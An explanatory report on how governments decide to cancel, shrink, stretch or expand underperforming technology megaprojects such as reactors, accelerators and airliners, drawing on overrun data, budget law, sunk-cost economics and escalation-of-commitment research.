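# When governments abandon or double down on underperforming technology megaprojects

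## What does it mean for a government to abandon a project or double down on it?

Governments pay for large technologies that private firms will not develop alone, such as airliners, reactors, particle accelerators and new kinds of computer. Most of these programmes miss the cost, schedule or results that their backers promised, and governments react in very different ways. The US Congress stopped paying for an American supersonic airliner in 1971, while Britain and France finished Concorde, which was also late and far over budget. In 1993 Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator whose tunnel was partly dug, but kept funding a space station whose costs had also grown. Governments may face the same choice over state-backed AI compute, meaning data centres and AI chips that a government owns, subsidises, guarantees demand for or officially sponsors.

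### What counts as a technology megaproject

A megaproject is a single project, or a tightly linked programme, that costs roughly a billion dollars or more. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014) adds that megaprojects take a long time to build, involve many public and private parties, and affect millions of people. The billion-dollar threshold is a convention, and *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (Locatelli, 2018) cites scholars who would scale it to the size of a country's economy. A megaproject is underperforming when it takes longer, costs more or delivers less than its backers promised at approval, whether or not it is still worth finishing.

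Planners of the first plant of a new reactor type can know much less beforehand than planners of a road or bridge megaproject. A highway agency can adjust its cost estimate towards what earlier bridges cost, a method called reference class forecasting. Fusion power plants have no past fleet to compare against, according to *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026).

Demand is also harder to forecast for a new technology than for a road. Flyvbjerg estimates that road traffic has about an even chance of missing its forecast by more than 20 per cent, even though planners can count the cars on nearby roads. Planners of an aircraft faster than any in service have no existing passengers to count.

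A new technology also tends to have one main buyer. A builder who loses one bridge contract can bid for the next, but the government that pays for a prototype reactor is usually its first customer too. If it stops paying, the contractors have nowhere else to sell what they have made. The government may also depend on a single supplier. Once work is under way, it may be unable to refuse more money, a condition economists call a soft budget constraint.

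*Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares final with estimated costs, net of inflation, for 11,011 projects of 23 types. The average overrun was 15 per cent for roads, 26 per cent for bridges, 60 per cent for aerospace, 73 per cent for IT and 120 per cent for nuclear power. Solar farms had the smallest, at 1 per cent. The paper attributes this to modularity, since a solar farm repeats one small unit thousands of times, whereas engineers tailor most nuclear plants to a single site.

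### Six outcomes

Six outcomes describe what governments have done with projects better than the everyday distinction between cancelling and carrying on. The examples in the table are invented.

| Outcome | What the government does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel | Stops the project early | A ministry halts a half-built reactor and pays off the contractors. |
| Shrink | Cuts its size | A parliament pays for three research satellites instead of eight. |
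| Stretch | Delays it and keeps the goal | A fusion machine due in 2030 gets a smaller yearly budget and a new date of 2036. |
| Redefine | Gives it a new goal | An agency turns a failing airliner programme into research on quieter engines. |
| Expire | Lets it end at its planned date | A ten-year computing programme closes on time, without the machine it promised. |
| Expand | Gives it more money or scope | After two failed launches, a cabinet doubles a rocket's budget. |

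In the simplest sense, abandoning a project means cancelling it and doubling down means expanding it. Most government decisions fall between the two, and one programme can have several outcomes in turn. For example, a ministry may extend a reactor project's schedule, shrink the project two years later and then let the rest expire.

Flyvbjerg describes a common pattern he calls "break-fix", in which optimistic estimates fail, managers pause and reorganise the project, sometimes refinance it, and eventually deliver some version of the original plan. A simple count of cancellations would record all of these projects as survivors. Cancellation also varies in degree. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, notes that the Pentagon can stop work at once and hand the technology to other programmes, or cut a contract's scope and finish a limited part.

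Governments can also limit spending by shrinking a project or stretching its schedule, but some projects allow neither. Olympic hosts cannot move the opening ceremony or drop half the events, so they pay more when problems arise. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (2024) reports an average cost overrun of 159 per cent for the Games.

Official figures sometimes make a programme that the government shrank look like one that its managers failed to control. When the Pentagon orders fewer aircraft than it planned, it spreads the development cost over fewer of them, so each one costs more. *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) cites such cuts as a direct cause of some reported overruns.

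Choosing among the six outcomes involves three kinds of cost. Sunk cost is money already spent that cannot be recovered, and economists generally hold that it should not affect the decision. Cost to complete is the money still needed to finish, as estimated when the decision is made. Exit cost covers the contract penalties, clean-up, treaty claims and political damage that result from stopping. After reviewing past Pentagon terminations, GAO concluded that the penalties for ending contracts are seldom a good reason to continue a programme that should otherwise end.

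Escalation of commitment means investing more in a failing course of action because of what has already been invested. Because the term implies a motive, budget figures alone cannot prove it. A government may instead expand a late programme because the latest tests went well, or because a rival country has started its own.

### Who can refuse the money

Most large programmes in the United States depend on yearly votes. Agencies can spend only under an appropriation, a law that fixes the purpose, the amount and the period in which they may commit the money. The House and Senate Appropriations Committees each have 12 subcommittees, and each subcommittee handles one regular spending bill a year (Saturno and Lynch, *The Appropriations Process*, 2022). A programme therefore needs approval every year from a subcommittee and a full committee in each chamber, then from both chambers and the president.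 One of them can remove the money, though another may restore it.

A programme therefore needs a sponsor, meaning the minister, agency head, legislator or party whose support keeps it funded. For the same reason, contractors have an incentive to spread their work across many districts. Political scientists call it distributive politics when legislators back a programme because its contracts and jobs go to their own districts.

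An appropriation lasts one fiscal year by default, but Congress can make it available for several years or indefinitely, and often does so for long construction projects. This protects a programme less than it seems to. Five-year money gives an agency five years to sign contracts, but it does not guarantee that Congress will vote another instalment next year. *Appropriations Duration of Availability* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) notes that many accounts with multi-year money still receive it through annual votes. Congress sometimes votes funds a year or more ahead, but only for a few programmes, which tend to be entitlements or services for vulnerable people. It can also take these funds back. In its 2012 budget, it withdrew $650 million of a $4 billion advance for rental housing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Advance Appropriations, Forward Funding, and Advance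 Funding*.

Presidents have lately found another way to refuse to spend money Congress has approved. In a "pocket rescission", the president asks Congress to cancel funds so close to the end of the fiscal year that they lapse before anyone can use them. GAO concluded in *What is a "Pocket Rescission" and is It Legal?* (2025) that the law does not allow this. Even so, $4.9 billion of foreign aid lapsed this way in 2025. The Supreme Court let that cancellation stand without ruling on the tactic, and the White House used it again on 25 September 2026, as The UnPopulist (2026) reported in *Trump Unilaterally Cancels Congressionally Approved Spending on Immigration Services*.

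France authorises spending commitments separately from payments. *A Very Effective Tool for Budgeting Capital Expenditure* (Dubertret, 2022) describes this system, which dates from 1956 at the latest and which many other countries have copied. Commitment appropriations let a ministry sign contracts, and payment appropriations let it pay the bills. A three-year project might need 15 per cent of its money in the first year, 60 per cent in the second and 25 per cent in the third. By the second year, almost all the bills come from contracts already signed. The finance ministry can object beforehand, when it negotiates the payment schedule with the ministry in charge, and parliament can refuse the commitment. Once the contracts are signed, refusing to pay means breaking them and paying the exit cost.

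Treaties make refusal even harder. Seven parties signed the agreement for ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, in 2006: the European Atomic Energy Community, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. The agreement (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) has an initial term of 35 years, and the parties can end it sooner only if all of them agree. None could give notice to leave in the first ten years, and the European host cannot leave at all. A party that withdraws still owes its share of the construction cost. But each party raises its share through its own budget, so a legislature that dislikes the project can pay late, or too little, without leaving.

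### Falling behind is normal

Flyvbjerg's best-known figures, from 2014, are that nine out of ten megaprojects run over budget, about one in ten meets its schedule, and about one in ten delivers its expected benefits. He multiplied the three success rates and concluded that roughly one project in a thousand succeeds on all counts. This assumes that the three outcomes are independent, which is unlikely because delay raises cost. Later counts from a larger database are milder. In a summary of their book *How Big Things Get Done*, Flyvbjerg and Gardner report that nearly 48 per cent of big projects finish on budget, 8.5 per cent on budget and on time, and 0.5 per cent on budget, on time and with the promised benefits. In the 2026 data, 5,596 of the 11,011 projects, or just over half, ran over budget.

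The gap between nine in ten and one in two probably comes from which projects the researchers counted. Almost half of the 2026 sample consists of IT projects, and in some categories the average project cost only tens of millions of dollars, far less than a megaproject costs. IT projects overran by 73 per cent on average, but only 18 per cent of them overran by more than half, so a minority of very large overruns raises the average.

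Locatelli cites an analysis of 318 industrial megaprojects in which the great majority count as failures on budget, schedule and early operation, but also cites critics who would judge such projects over a much longer period and by their effects on more people. The critics may be right about how to measure a project's value. But if nearly every megaproject misses a promise, forecasters still cannot use missed promises to predict which ones a government will cancel.

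American weapons programmes give a rough indication of how often a government ends over-budget projects when termination is the legal default. Under the Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982, a programme is in critical breach once its cost runs 25 per cent over its current estimate or 50 per cent over the original one. Since 2009 the law has presumed that such a programme will end unless the defence secretary certifies it. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, counted 37 breaches from 2007 to 2015, of which 24 were critical. According to the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, only four programmes ended through the Act. That is about one for every six critical breaches. The total number ended because of cost is somewhat higher, since the Pentagon has also ended some on its own initiative, as Serbu, a reporter for Federal News Network, notes.

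The pattern is similar in Britain. In July, the National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA, 2026) published an annual report listing 189 major government projects, 34 of them rated red, meaning they had serious problems that needed urgent attention. Over the year, 42 projects left the list. Departments reported 26 of them as delivered, and the government closed seven early. Only three of the 42 were rated red when they left, so at least four of the seven closed projects were not rated red, while dozens of red-rated projects continued.

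These numbers also give a rough hazard rate, the chance that a government ends an existing programme in a given year. The previous year's list had 213 projects, so seven closures give a rate of about 3 per cent. The list includes submarines, railways and reforms of benefit payments, so the rate for technology megaprojects may be quite different.

### Why famous cases mislead

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases. Famous programmes are a poor source of base rates. Cohen, Noll and colleagues studied six American technology programmes in detail in *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), including the supersonic airliner, the space shuttle and the breeder reactor. Histories like theirs can show how officials came to continue, end or redirect a programme, but six cases cannot show how often each of these happens.

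Selection bias has misled scholars before. In the 1960s the economist Albert Hirschman argued that it helps when planners underestimate difficulties, because human ingenuity then overcomes them. He drew on 11 projects, and Flyvbjerg recounts that Hirschman admitted to a colleague that he had deliberately stressed the unexpected successes. An earlier study by the historian John Sawyer had inspired Hirschman, and Sawyer had openly left out the failures.

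Current lists of megaprojects are skewed towards failures. Flyvbjerg and his associates could not find enough successful megaprojects to assemble a large sample, which he takes as proof that success is rare. The shortage may partly reflect missing records, since auditors and reporters have little to write about when a project opens on time.

Projects that end quietly are even harder to trace. Dubertret notes that payments on public investment often fall short of the sums committed because some projects are never completed, so in the accounts these endings appear only as unspent money. Eight of the 42 projects that left the British list did so because they no longer met its criteria, which can happen after a change of scope or cost. In April 2026, NISTA cut the list to about 80 projects and left the others to their departments, so anyone who wants to follow those will have to check each department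 separately.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues measure overruns from the investment decision to the day a project goes live, so their figures leave out projects that governments stop halfway. They also used only projects with good written records, and warn that organisations able to supply such records probably manage their projects better than most.

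## When does it make sense to keep paying for a project that is behind?

A government with a late project cannot get back what it has spent, so its decision concerns only the money still to come. Write *B* for the benefit it now expects from the finished project, *C* for the cost to complete and *E* for the exit cost. Finishing yields *B* − *C* and stopping yields −*E*, so continuing makes sense when

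*B* − *C* > −*E*

This rule excludes sunk costs. Continuing a project only because of past spending is the sunk cost fallacy, also known as the Concorde fallacy.

Suppose a ministry approved a reactor at a planned cost of $10 billion. It has spent $8 billion, and its engineers estimate that finishing will take another $7 billion. The finished reactor would now be worth $9 billion, and stopping would cost $1 billion in penalties and clean-up. From this point, finishing would gain a net $2 billion and stopping would lose $1 billion. Counting the $8 billion already spent, finishing would lose $6 billion overall and stopping would lose $9 billion. The ministry should therefore finish, even though approving the reactor would have been a mistake if anyone had known it would cost $15 billion.

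The answer depends heavily on the estimated cost to complete, 7. If the true cost is 1.8 times as high, or 12.6, finishing yields −3.6 and the ministry should stop. Finishing and stopping are equally good when the true cost is (*B* + *E*)/*C* times the estimate, here 10/7, or about 1.43. Overruns of more than 43 per cent are common enough in nuclear construction that the ministry should not rely on its engineers' estimate without checking it.

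Under *Circular No. A-94 Revised* (1992), from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), American agencies should ignore sunk costs and use past experience only to estimate future costs and benefits. The circular applies to decisions to start, renew or expand a programme. OMB's *Circular No. A-94* (2023) added decisions to contract or stop one, but Vought (2025), in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, revoked that version and restored the 1992 text. The reversal may matter little in practice, since a programme that needs new money every year also needs renewing.

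British officials must likewise leave sunk costs out of their appraisals, but *The Green Book* (2026), the Treasury's appraisal manual, adds that they should consider what else they could do with assets they have already paid for. If the ministry could sell the reactor site and its equipment for 4, stopping would yield 4 − 1 = 3, and it should stop after all.

### Estimates that never fall

The rule can go badly wrong when officials apply it every year to a biased estimate. Suppose the ministry spends 1 a year on the reactor, and each year the engineers report that 7 more is needed. Every review then favours continuing by the same margin, and the rule sets no limit on total spending.

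A reviewer can correct for this by using past spending to judge how reliable the estimates are. By the fourth review, the ministry has spent another 3 and still needs 7, so the work the engineers first estimated at 7 will cost at least 10. If the current estimate is too low by the same proportion, finishing will cost another 10, and the ministry gains nothing by continuing.

| Review | Spent so far | Estimate to complete | Finishing yields, taking the estimate at face value | Finishing yields, if the estimate is as wrong as the first one |
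|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 11 | 7 | 2 | −1 |
| 6 | 13 | 7 | 2 | −3 |
| 11 | 18 | 7 | 2 | −8 |

Stopping yields −1 at every review, so it is the better choice on the corrected figures from the fifth review onwards. The correction can also mislead. If the engineers have found and fixed the cause of the delays, the latest estimate may be right, and the ministry should finish the project even if it has been given the same estimate many times before.

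An honest estimate of the remaining cost can also return to the same figure repeatedly. *Setbacks, Shutdowns, and Overruns* (Feng, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) models a project that needs a fixed stretch of work without a setback, and each setback sends it back to the beginning. Suppose it needs four trouble-free years, costs 1 unit a year, and has a setback every four years on average. Its expected remaining cost is about 6.9 units at the start and after every setback. If the finished project is worth 9 units, the sponsor should carry on each time, even though about one such project in ten will have five or more setbacks. Unlike the reactor's estimate, this one falls while work goes well.

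A sponsor who depends on the contractor's reports cannot easily tell these cases apart. Feng and colleagues model a contractor who can divert money and blame invented setbacks. With a fixed deadline, a contractor who has a late setback can no longer finish in time and has no reason to keep working. With unlimited extensions, the contractor can keep reporting setbacks indefinitely. The best contract in the model sets a soft deadline. If a setback leaves too little time to finish before it, the sponsor either cancels the project or extends the deadline, at random and with odds set in advance. The sponsor will sometimes cancel a project that is worth finishing, because the threat of cancellation deters the contractor from diverting money and inventing setbacks.

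Few ministers would let chance decide whether to cancel a reactor, but yearly votes in a legislature may unintentionally have a similar effect, because contractors cannot be sure of next year's money. In the model, a sponsor who cannot commit to random cancellation does best to allow a longer schedule from the start, even though the project is then worth less to it. Even a well-managed project can therefore overrun or be cancelled without producing anything.

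### Paying to find out

Sometimes the next payment is worth making because it will reveal the project's full cost. *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck, 1992) gives the example of a project that is worth 2.8 when finished and whose first phase costs 1. After that phase, the project is equally likely to be complete or to need a second phase costing 4. The expected total cost is 3, so on a conventional calculation the project loses 0.2. But an investor who pays for the first phase and stops if a second is needed can expect to gain 0.4, because a 50% chance of receiving 2.8 is worth 1.4 and the first phase costs 1.

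The gain depends on being able to stop. An investor who will always pay for the second phase again has an expected loss of 0.2. An exit cost of 1 would also turn the gain into an expected loss of 0.1. A government that funds a prototype to see whether it works gets this benefit only if it is prepared to end the programme if the prototype fails.

Pindyck calls this kind of doubt technical uncertainty: nobody knows how much work the project needs until someone does it. He works out how much more an investor should accept because of it. When the interest rate is zero, the highest expected cost worth taking on equals the value of the finished project multiplied by

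1 + *s*²/(1 + *s*²)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the cost, as a fraction of the expected cost. Pindyck considers values of 25 to 50 per cent quite usual for *s*, and these raise the limit by about 6 to 20 per cent. In the reactor example, where the exit cost adds 1 to the value of finishing, an *s* of 50 per cent would raise the highest acceptable cost to complete from 10 to 12. An expected cost of 12.6 would still be too high.

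Some costs, such as wages, materials and compliance with safety rules, change whether or not anyone is building. Pindyck calls this input cost uncertainty, and it favours waiting. Suppose a project worth 3.2 costs 3 today, and next year the cost is equally likely to fall to 2 or rise to 4. Building now gains 0.2, while waiting and building only if the cost falls gains 0.6 on average.

Pindyck applied both ideas to American nuclear plants at the end of 1982, about three years after the Three Mile Island accident, when safety rules were changing unpredictably. A finished kilowatt of capacity was worth about $2,000, and utilities expected it to cost $1,435 on average. Without uncertainty, building made sense up to an expected cost of $1,550, which is below $2,000 because the plant would take about ten years to build. Technical uncertainty alone raised the limit to between $1,609 and $1,881.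 Adding uncertainty about input costs, mostly from regulation, lowered it to between $1,251 and $1,293 on a low estimate of that uncertainty and to less than $900 on a high one. On the high estimate, utilities would have done well to stop building even plants that were 40 per cent complete.

This result assumes that a utility can stop at no cost and resume later. Penalties and decaying equipment would make stopping less attractive. The result also fits only some of the cancellations of the time. The Washington Public Power Supply System, a public body, cancelled four of its five plants when they were between 5 and 50 per cent complete, roughly the range where Pindyck's figures support stopping. But the Zimmer plant was more than 90 per cent complete when its owner abandoned it. A tenth of the average plant's cost was only about $144 a kilowatt, so abandoning Zimmer made sense only if finishing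 it would have cost several times that much.

Pindyck's distinction between technical uncertainty and uncertainty about outside conditions gives a rough test for government research programmes. Technical uncertainty is usually the larger problem in research and development, which favours spending enough to resolve it. When the doubt is about future prices or regulation, a government learns just as much by slowing the project down, provided that the delay does not itself add much to the cost.

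### When past spending is a legitimate reason

Past spending can also matter to the decision, even if it isn't counted as a cost. *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010) argues that it is often rational to take sunk costs into account because they provide information, affect reputations, or leave less money and time for anything else.

Past failures can raise or lower the expected chance of success. Suppose engineers know that a fault lies in one of ten components and test one a year. Their chance of finding it rises from one in ten in the first year to one in five in the sixth, so five years of failure are a reason to continue. Now suppose there is an even chance that a design can never work, and that if it can, each year brings a 20 per cent chance of success. The chance of success falls from 10 per cent in the first year to about 5 per cent after five failures. According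 to an earlier version of the paper, quoted in the online essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, past investment is irrelevant only if the chance of success stays exactly constant.

Past spending may also help people who have forgotten why they began a project. *Mnemonomics* (2011) proposes that they can take the size of their investment as a sign that they once had good reasons. Governments forget easily because ministers and officials move on while a reactor is under construction. The inference works better for money that an earlier government chose to spend than for money it lost to overruns. In the reactor example, the original approval of 10 is some evidence of what the project seemed to be worth, but the growth to 15 is not.

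A government that often abandons projects will find it harder to recruit partners, and contractors may charge more to cover the risk. These future costs belong in *E*. A minister's wish to avoid embarrassment does not, although the two can be hard to tell apart in a cabinet discussion. A reputation for finishing is less valuable if the government completes projects long after they stop being worthwhile, because that record would encourage contractors to bid too low.

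Limits on money and time can justify continuing with a flawed design because they make the alternatives worse, even though they don't make the design any better. A government that has used up most of its research budget on one reactor design may be unable to afford a fresh start on a better one. A country that must replace its power stations by a fixed date has fewer years to recover the cost of switching designs.

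Some choices involve aims that officials cannot measure on a single scale, such as scientific knowledge and national prestige. The business school IESE describes work by Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie, who argue that people with incomplete preferences can reasonably stick to an earlier choice for the sake of consistency. This may justify continuing a programme that is hard to compare with the alternative, but it is a poor reason to continue one that is clearly worse.

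### What an outsider needs to know

None of this is visible in a project's total cost or the length of its delay, so a government's decision to continue does not prove that it made a mistake. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (2024) warns outsiders against urging researchers to give up. In its model, a rational researcher may search forever for a prize of limited value, adjusting the intensity of the search after each failure. For a government, the equivalent would be to shrink or stretch a programme after bad results. But the researcher in the model weighs its own costs against its own prize, whereas officials who continue a public programme spend other people's money.

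To show that continuing was a mistake, a critic needs the benefit, the cost to complete and the exit cost as estimated on the day of the decision. The history of earlier estimates matters as much as the latest one. Pindyck could judge the nuclear plants because the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, published quarterly cost estimates for each plant under construction or planned. They also need to know what the government expected to learn from the next payment, and whether anyone would have stopped the work if the news had been bad.

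Evidence that decision-makers wrongly continue a project because of past spending usually comes from cases where that spending varied for reasons unrelated to the project's prospects. In *In Too Deep*, Guenzel (2025) found that companies were less likely to sell a business they had bought if stock market swings raised its price after the deal was binding. Government projects rarely allow such a clean test.

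The benefit of finishing a project is often unquantified, especially when the aim is security or prestige. An outsider can then ask how large the benefit would have to be to justify finishing, a method called break-even analysis that the US Office of Management and Budget recommended in 2023. A ministry that pays 7 to finish a reactor when it could stop for 1 is acting as if the finished reactor were worth at least 6. If finishing actually costs 12.6, the reactor would have to be worth at least 11.6.

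## Why do governments keep paying beyond that point?

Psychologists argue that people put more into a failing project to justify what they have already put in. Some economists argue that each further payment can be worthwhile for the funder, even if it would have refused the project had it known the full cost. Others point out that politicians benefit from a programme's contracts and jobs whether or not the technology works.

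These explanations lead to different forecasts. If people are defending their own decisions, a project should be most at risk when those who approved it leave office. If the funder's position is the reason, the risk should rise when someone else has to make the next payment. If contracts keep a project going, it should be safest while it employs many people in many districts.

### Justifying an earlier decision

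The organisational psychologist Barry Staw introduced the idea of escalation of commitment in *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976). In his experiment, 240 business students acted as executives of a company with two divisions. Half chose which division would receive $10 million for research, while the others learned that a predecessor had chosen. All of them then read that the chosen division had done either well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Students who had chosen a division that did badly gave it about $13 million on average. The other three groups gave the chosen division between $8 million and $10 million.

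Students whose chosen division did well gave it only about $9 million. Students probably thought well of the division they picked, but that reason to keep backing it would apply at least as strongly after good results as after bad ones.

Later researchers have had mixed success in repeating the result. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support from a preregistered replication, in which researchers commit to their methods before collecting data.

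Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, ran ten experiments on how money already spent affects decisions. In one, students imagined that they ran an airline company developing a plane that radar could not detect. A rival had just begun selling a faster and more economical one. When the $10 million project was 90 per cent complete, 41 of 48 students chose to spend the last $1 million. When the company had spent nothing and an employee proposed spending $1 million on such a plane, only 10 of 60 agreed. Responsibility mattered less than in Staw's experiment, as 37 of the 58 students who read about somebody else's company would still have finished the plane.

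Students told that the plane was nearly finished also gave it a better chance of commercial success, 41 per cent against 34 per cent among those told that nobody had started it. If officials do the same, past spending will raise their forecast of a project's benefits as well as their willingness to pay for the project.

A weakness of the plane experiment is that the two groups of students would not have received the same plane for their $1 million, since one group was completing a $10 million aircraft. Arkes and Blumer therefore raised the price of the proposed plane to $10 million, and again only 10 of 60 students agreed. But the new plane then cost ten times as much to complete as the old one. Meyer (2012), in *Project selection and termination*, describes a related argument by the researchers Conlon and Garland that earlier studies had confused money spent with closeness to completion.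 As a project nears its end, people may forget what it was for and simply want to finish it.

Another of the ten experiments has a similar problem. Students imagined that they had paid for a $100 ski trip and a $50 ski trip on the same weekend, and that they would enjoy the cheaper one more. Of 61 students, 33 chose the $100 trip. But when another group imagined winning a free choice between the two trips, 44 of 86 chose the $100 one. The students in the first group may therefore have chosen the $100 trip more because of its higher price than to avoid waste.

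The paper's best evidence comes from real purchases. Arkes and Blumer randomly charged buyers $15, $13 or $8 for theatre season tickets. Over the first half of the season, buyers who paid full price used 4.1 tickets on average, and those who got either discount used 3.3. In the second half, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Building a reactor takes much longer than a theatre season, although its sponsors also add new spending every year.

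*A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* combined 20 experiments and found a large average effect, which was stronger for IT projects. But the average may be a poor guide to decisions with real money. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, let participants make an initial investment and then asked whether they wanted to add to it. The more participants had invested, the less likely they were to continue. The researchers suggest that participants disliked risk and judged the second investment in isolation, or that they were especially averse to further losses. When the researchers asked about imaginary projects, they found the usual bias. *Still in search of the sunk cost bias*, another version of the paper, describes the few earlier studies with real incentives as inconclusive.

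Real stakes do not always remove the sunk cost bias. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, let people work for a lottery ticket, then offered to swap it for one that was better in every respect. Even so, 23 per cent of participants kept the worse ticket. The tendency to overvalue what one already owns explained only about a third of this.

### Do politicians behave the same way?

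*Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) tested how serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel make decisions. In the sunk-cost task, about 380 members of parliament voted on whether to extend a small loan programme. Past spending swayed them towards continuing more than it swayed ordinary citizens. Two of the researchers suggested in Good Authority's *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies* that this may help explain why governments pursue infrastructure projects long after they have become obsolete. That is possible, but the vote was hypothetical, and cancelling a loan programme does not leave a half-built plant.

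The people who later vote on a megaproject are often not those who approved it. *National Projects in Civilian Technology* notes that large American projects often outlast a presidential administration. Corporate takeovers give some idea of how much a change of decision-maker matters. Guenzel found that companies were reluctant to sell businesses that market swings had made more expensive to buy. This reluctance fell by 30 to 50 per cent once the chief executive who had bought them left, so at least half of it remained.

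Guenzel also considers whether the executives were rationally protecting their careers, since selling a business can look like admitting a bad purchase. He rejects this because the market swings were unrelated to the quality of the manager or the business. Stubbornness and career interest are much harder to separate in government. A new government's decision to cancel its predecessor's reactor doesn't prove much either, because the new government may have different information or priorities, just as a new chief executive may sell a business because the board wants a change of strategy.

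A common recommendation is that the people who make the first decision should not make the later ones. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested this in a working organisation and found that it reduced escalation only under some conditions.

New ministers may also have their own reasons to persist. In *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner ran three experiments with 3,888 participants in all. Observers saw people who kept investing in a failing course of action as more trustworthy, and entrusted them with 29 per cent more money. A minister who depends on public trust could therefore gain by continuing a project she privately thinks is a mistake.

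Politicians also use sunk costs to persuade others. In November 1981, Congress was reviewing the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a canal project in the American South that had already cost $1.1 billion. Senator Jeremiah Denton said that ending it would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". Arkes and Blumer acknowledge that he may have had other motives. The waterway runs through Alabama, the state he represented, so distributive politics would explain his speech equally well. Arkes and Blumer also quote a nuclear industry executive who hoped to get "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground" before opponents could challenge the plant's licence. If this tactic works, contractors will try to spend early, even if the design isn't finished.

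Some researchers doubt that outsiders can recognise escalation while a project is running, because its results can usually be interpreted in more than one way. Priandi, Fernandez and Sandeep, in *'Escalation of Commitment' as a Force for Good?*, describe an accounting system for the Indonesian government that failed its acceptance test in 2011 and did not pass until 2014. By 2018 it had replaced the old system throughout the agency that built it, and the agency was introducing it elsewhere. An observer in 2013 could reasonably have concluded that the project was failing. But this is only one case, and one of the three researchers worked for the agency.

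### A funder that cannot refuse

The Hungarian economist János Kornai coined the term "soft budget constraint" to describe the position of state-owned firms in socialist economies, which could rely on the government to cover their losses. In *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (1995), Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin showed how a funder can end up covering losses even if it makes no errors of judgement.

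Suppose a ministry invites companies to propose reactor designs. The companies know whether their designs are good, but the ministry finds out only after the first payment.

| | Good design | Bad design |
|---|---|---|
| First payment | 5 | 5 |
| Second payment needed | 0 | 5 |
| Worth when finished | 8 | 7 |
| Gain over the whole project | 3 | −3 |
| Gain from the second payment alone | – | 2 |

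A reactor with a bad design costs 10 and is worth 7, so the ministry would refuse it if it could recognise the design as bad. Once the ministry has spent the first 5, however, another 5 buys something worth 7, so it does better to pay than to stop. A company with a bad design can predict this. If it profits from finishing and would lose from an early end, it will apply as long as it expects the ministry to pay twice. With equal numbers of good and bad designs, the ministry gains nothing on average. If it could commit to refusing the second payment, only companies with good designs would apply, and the ministry would gain 3 from each.

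The ministry in this example attracts bad designs because it applies the decision rule for late projects correctly. The minister can announce that there will be no more money, but the companies know that keeping this promise would leave the ministry 2 worse off.

If the money instead comes from several funders, each with only 5 to spend, a company with a bad design needs a second funder, who will want a share of the proceeds. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, the value of a late project depends on how closely the first funder supervised it. A funder that must share the proceeds has less reason to supervise, so the finished reactor might be worth only 4 instead of 7. Nobody will pay another 5 for that, and a company that foresees this will not apply. Divided funding therefore discourages bad projects by making them unprofitable to rescue. But some good projects also need two payments, and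 small funders may refuse those too.

Yingyi Qian and Chenggang Xu applied the idea to research in *Innovation and Bureaucracy under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints* (1998). A central funder that knows it will not stop bad projects later has a reason to screen proposals more strictly at the start, so it rejects some promising ideas and delays others. The loss is greatest where little is known beforehand and projects are cheap to try, because the best approach there is to start many and stop most of them. A state that cannot stop projects is therefore less disadvantaged in expensive programmes that build on established knowledge.

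Economists have applied these models mainly to banks and to state firms in communist and formerly communist countries, so the argument is largely theoretical for reactors and spacecraft. It is weaker for funders that can earn a reputation for stopping projects. If one good and one bad design arrive in each round, a ministry that refuses a second payment loses 2 once and gains 3 in every later round, provided the companies believe it will refuse again. A research agency that awards hundreds of grants a year can earn such a reputation, but few ministries start enough megaprojects to benefit, and the minister who accepted the loss would probably have left before the next round.

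A legislature with many committees is more like one funder than several, because every committee draws on the same Treasury. Programmes that also need money from private companies are closer to having several funders, since a company can leave when it no longer expects a return.

### Contracts and votes

The economists Linda Cohen and Roger Noll looked for the explanation in politicians' interests. In *The Political Economy of Government Programs to Promote New Technology* (1983), they concluded that programmes to commercialise a technology are a relatively unattractive way of sending money to particular districts. Before work begins, the jobs are only a possibility, and legislators may not know which districts will get them.

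The incentives change once a project is running. According to Cohen and Noll, politicians then want to rush the research and move on to a demonstration. They continue projects after learning that the expected payoff is not worth the cost, and change the goal so that commercial use matters less. A demonstration appeals to politicians because a construction site employs more people than a laboratory and gives legislators something to show voters.

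According to *The American Prospect*, which draws on the 1991 book *The Technology Pork Barrel*, local benefits influence votes most when projects are mid-sized. Small projects bring too little money to a district to change a vote, and very large ones attract so much attention that party and ideology matter more. Local benefits may therefore explain less about support for megaprojects than for mid-sized ones.

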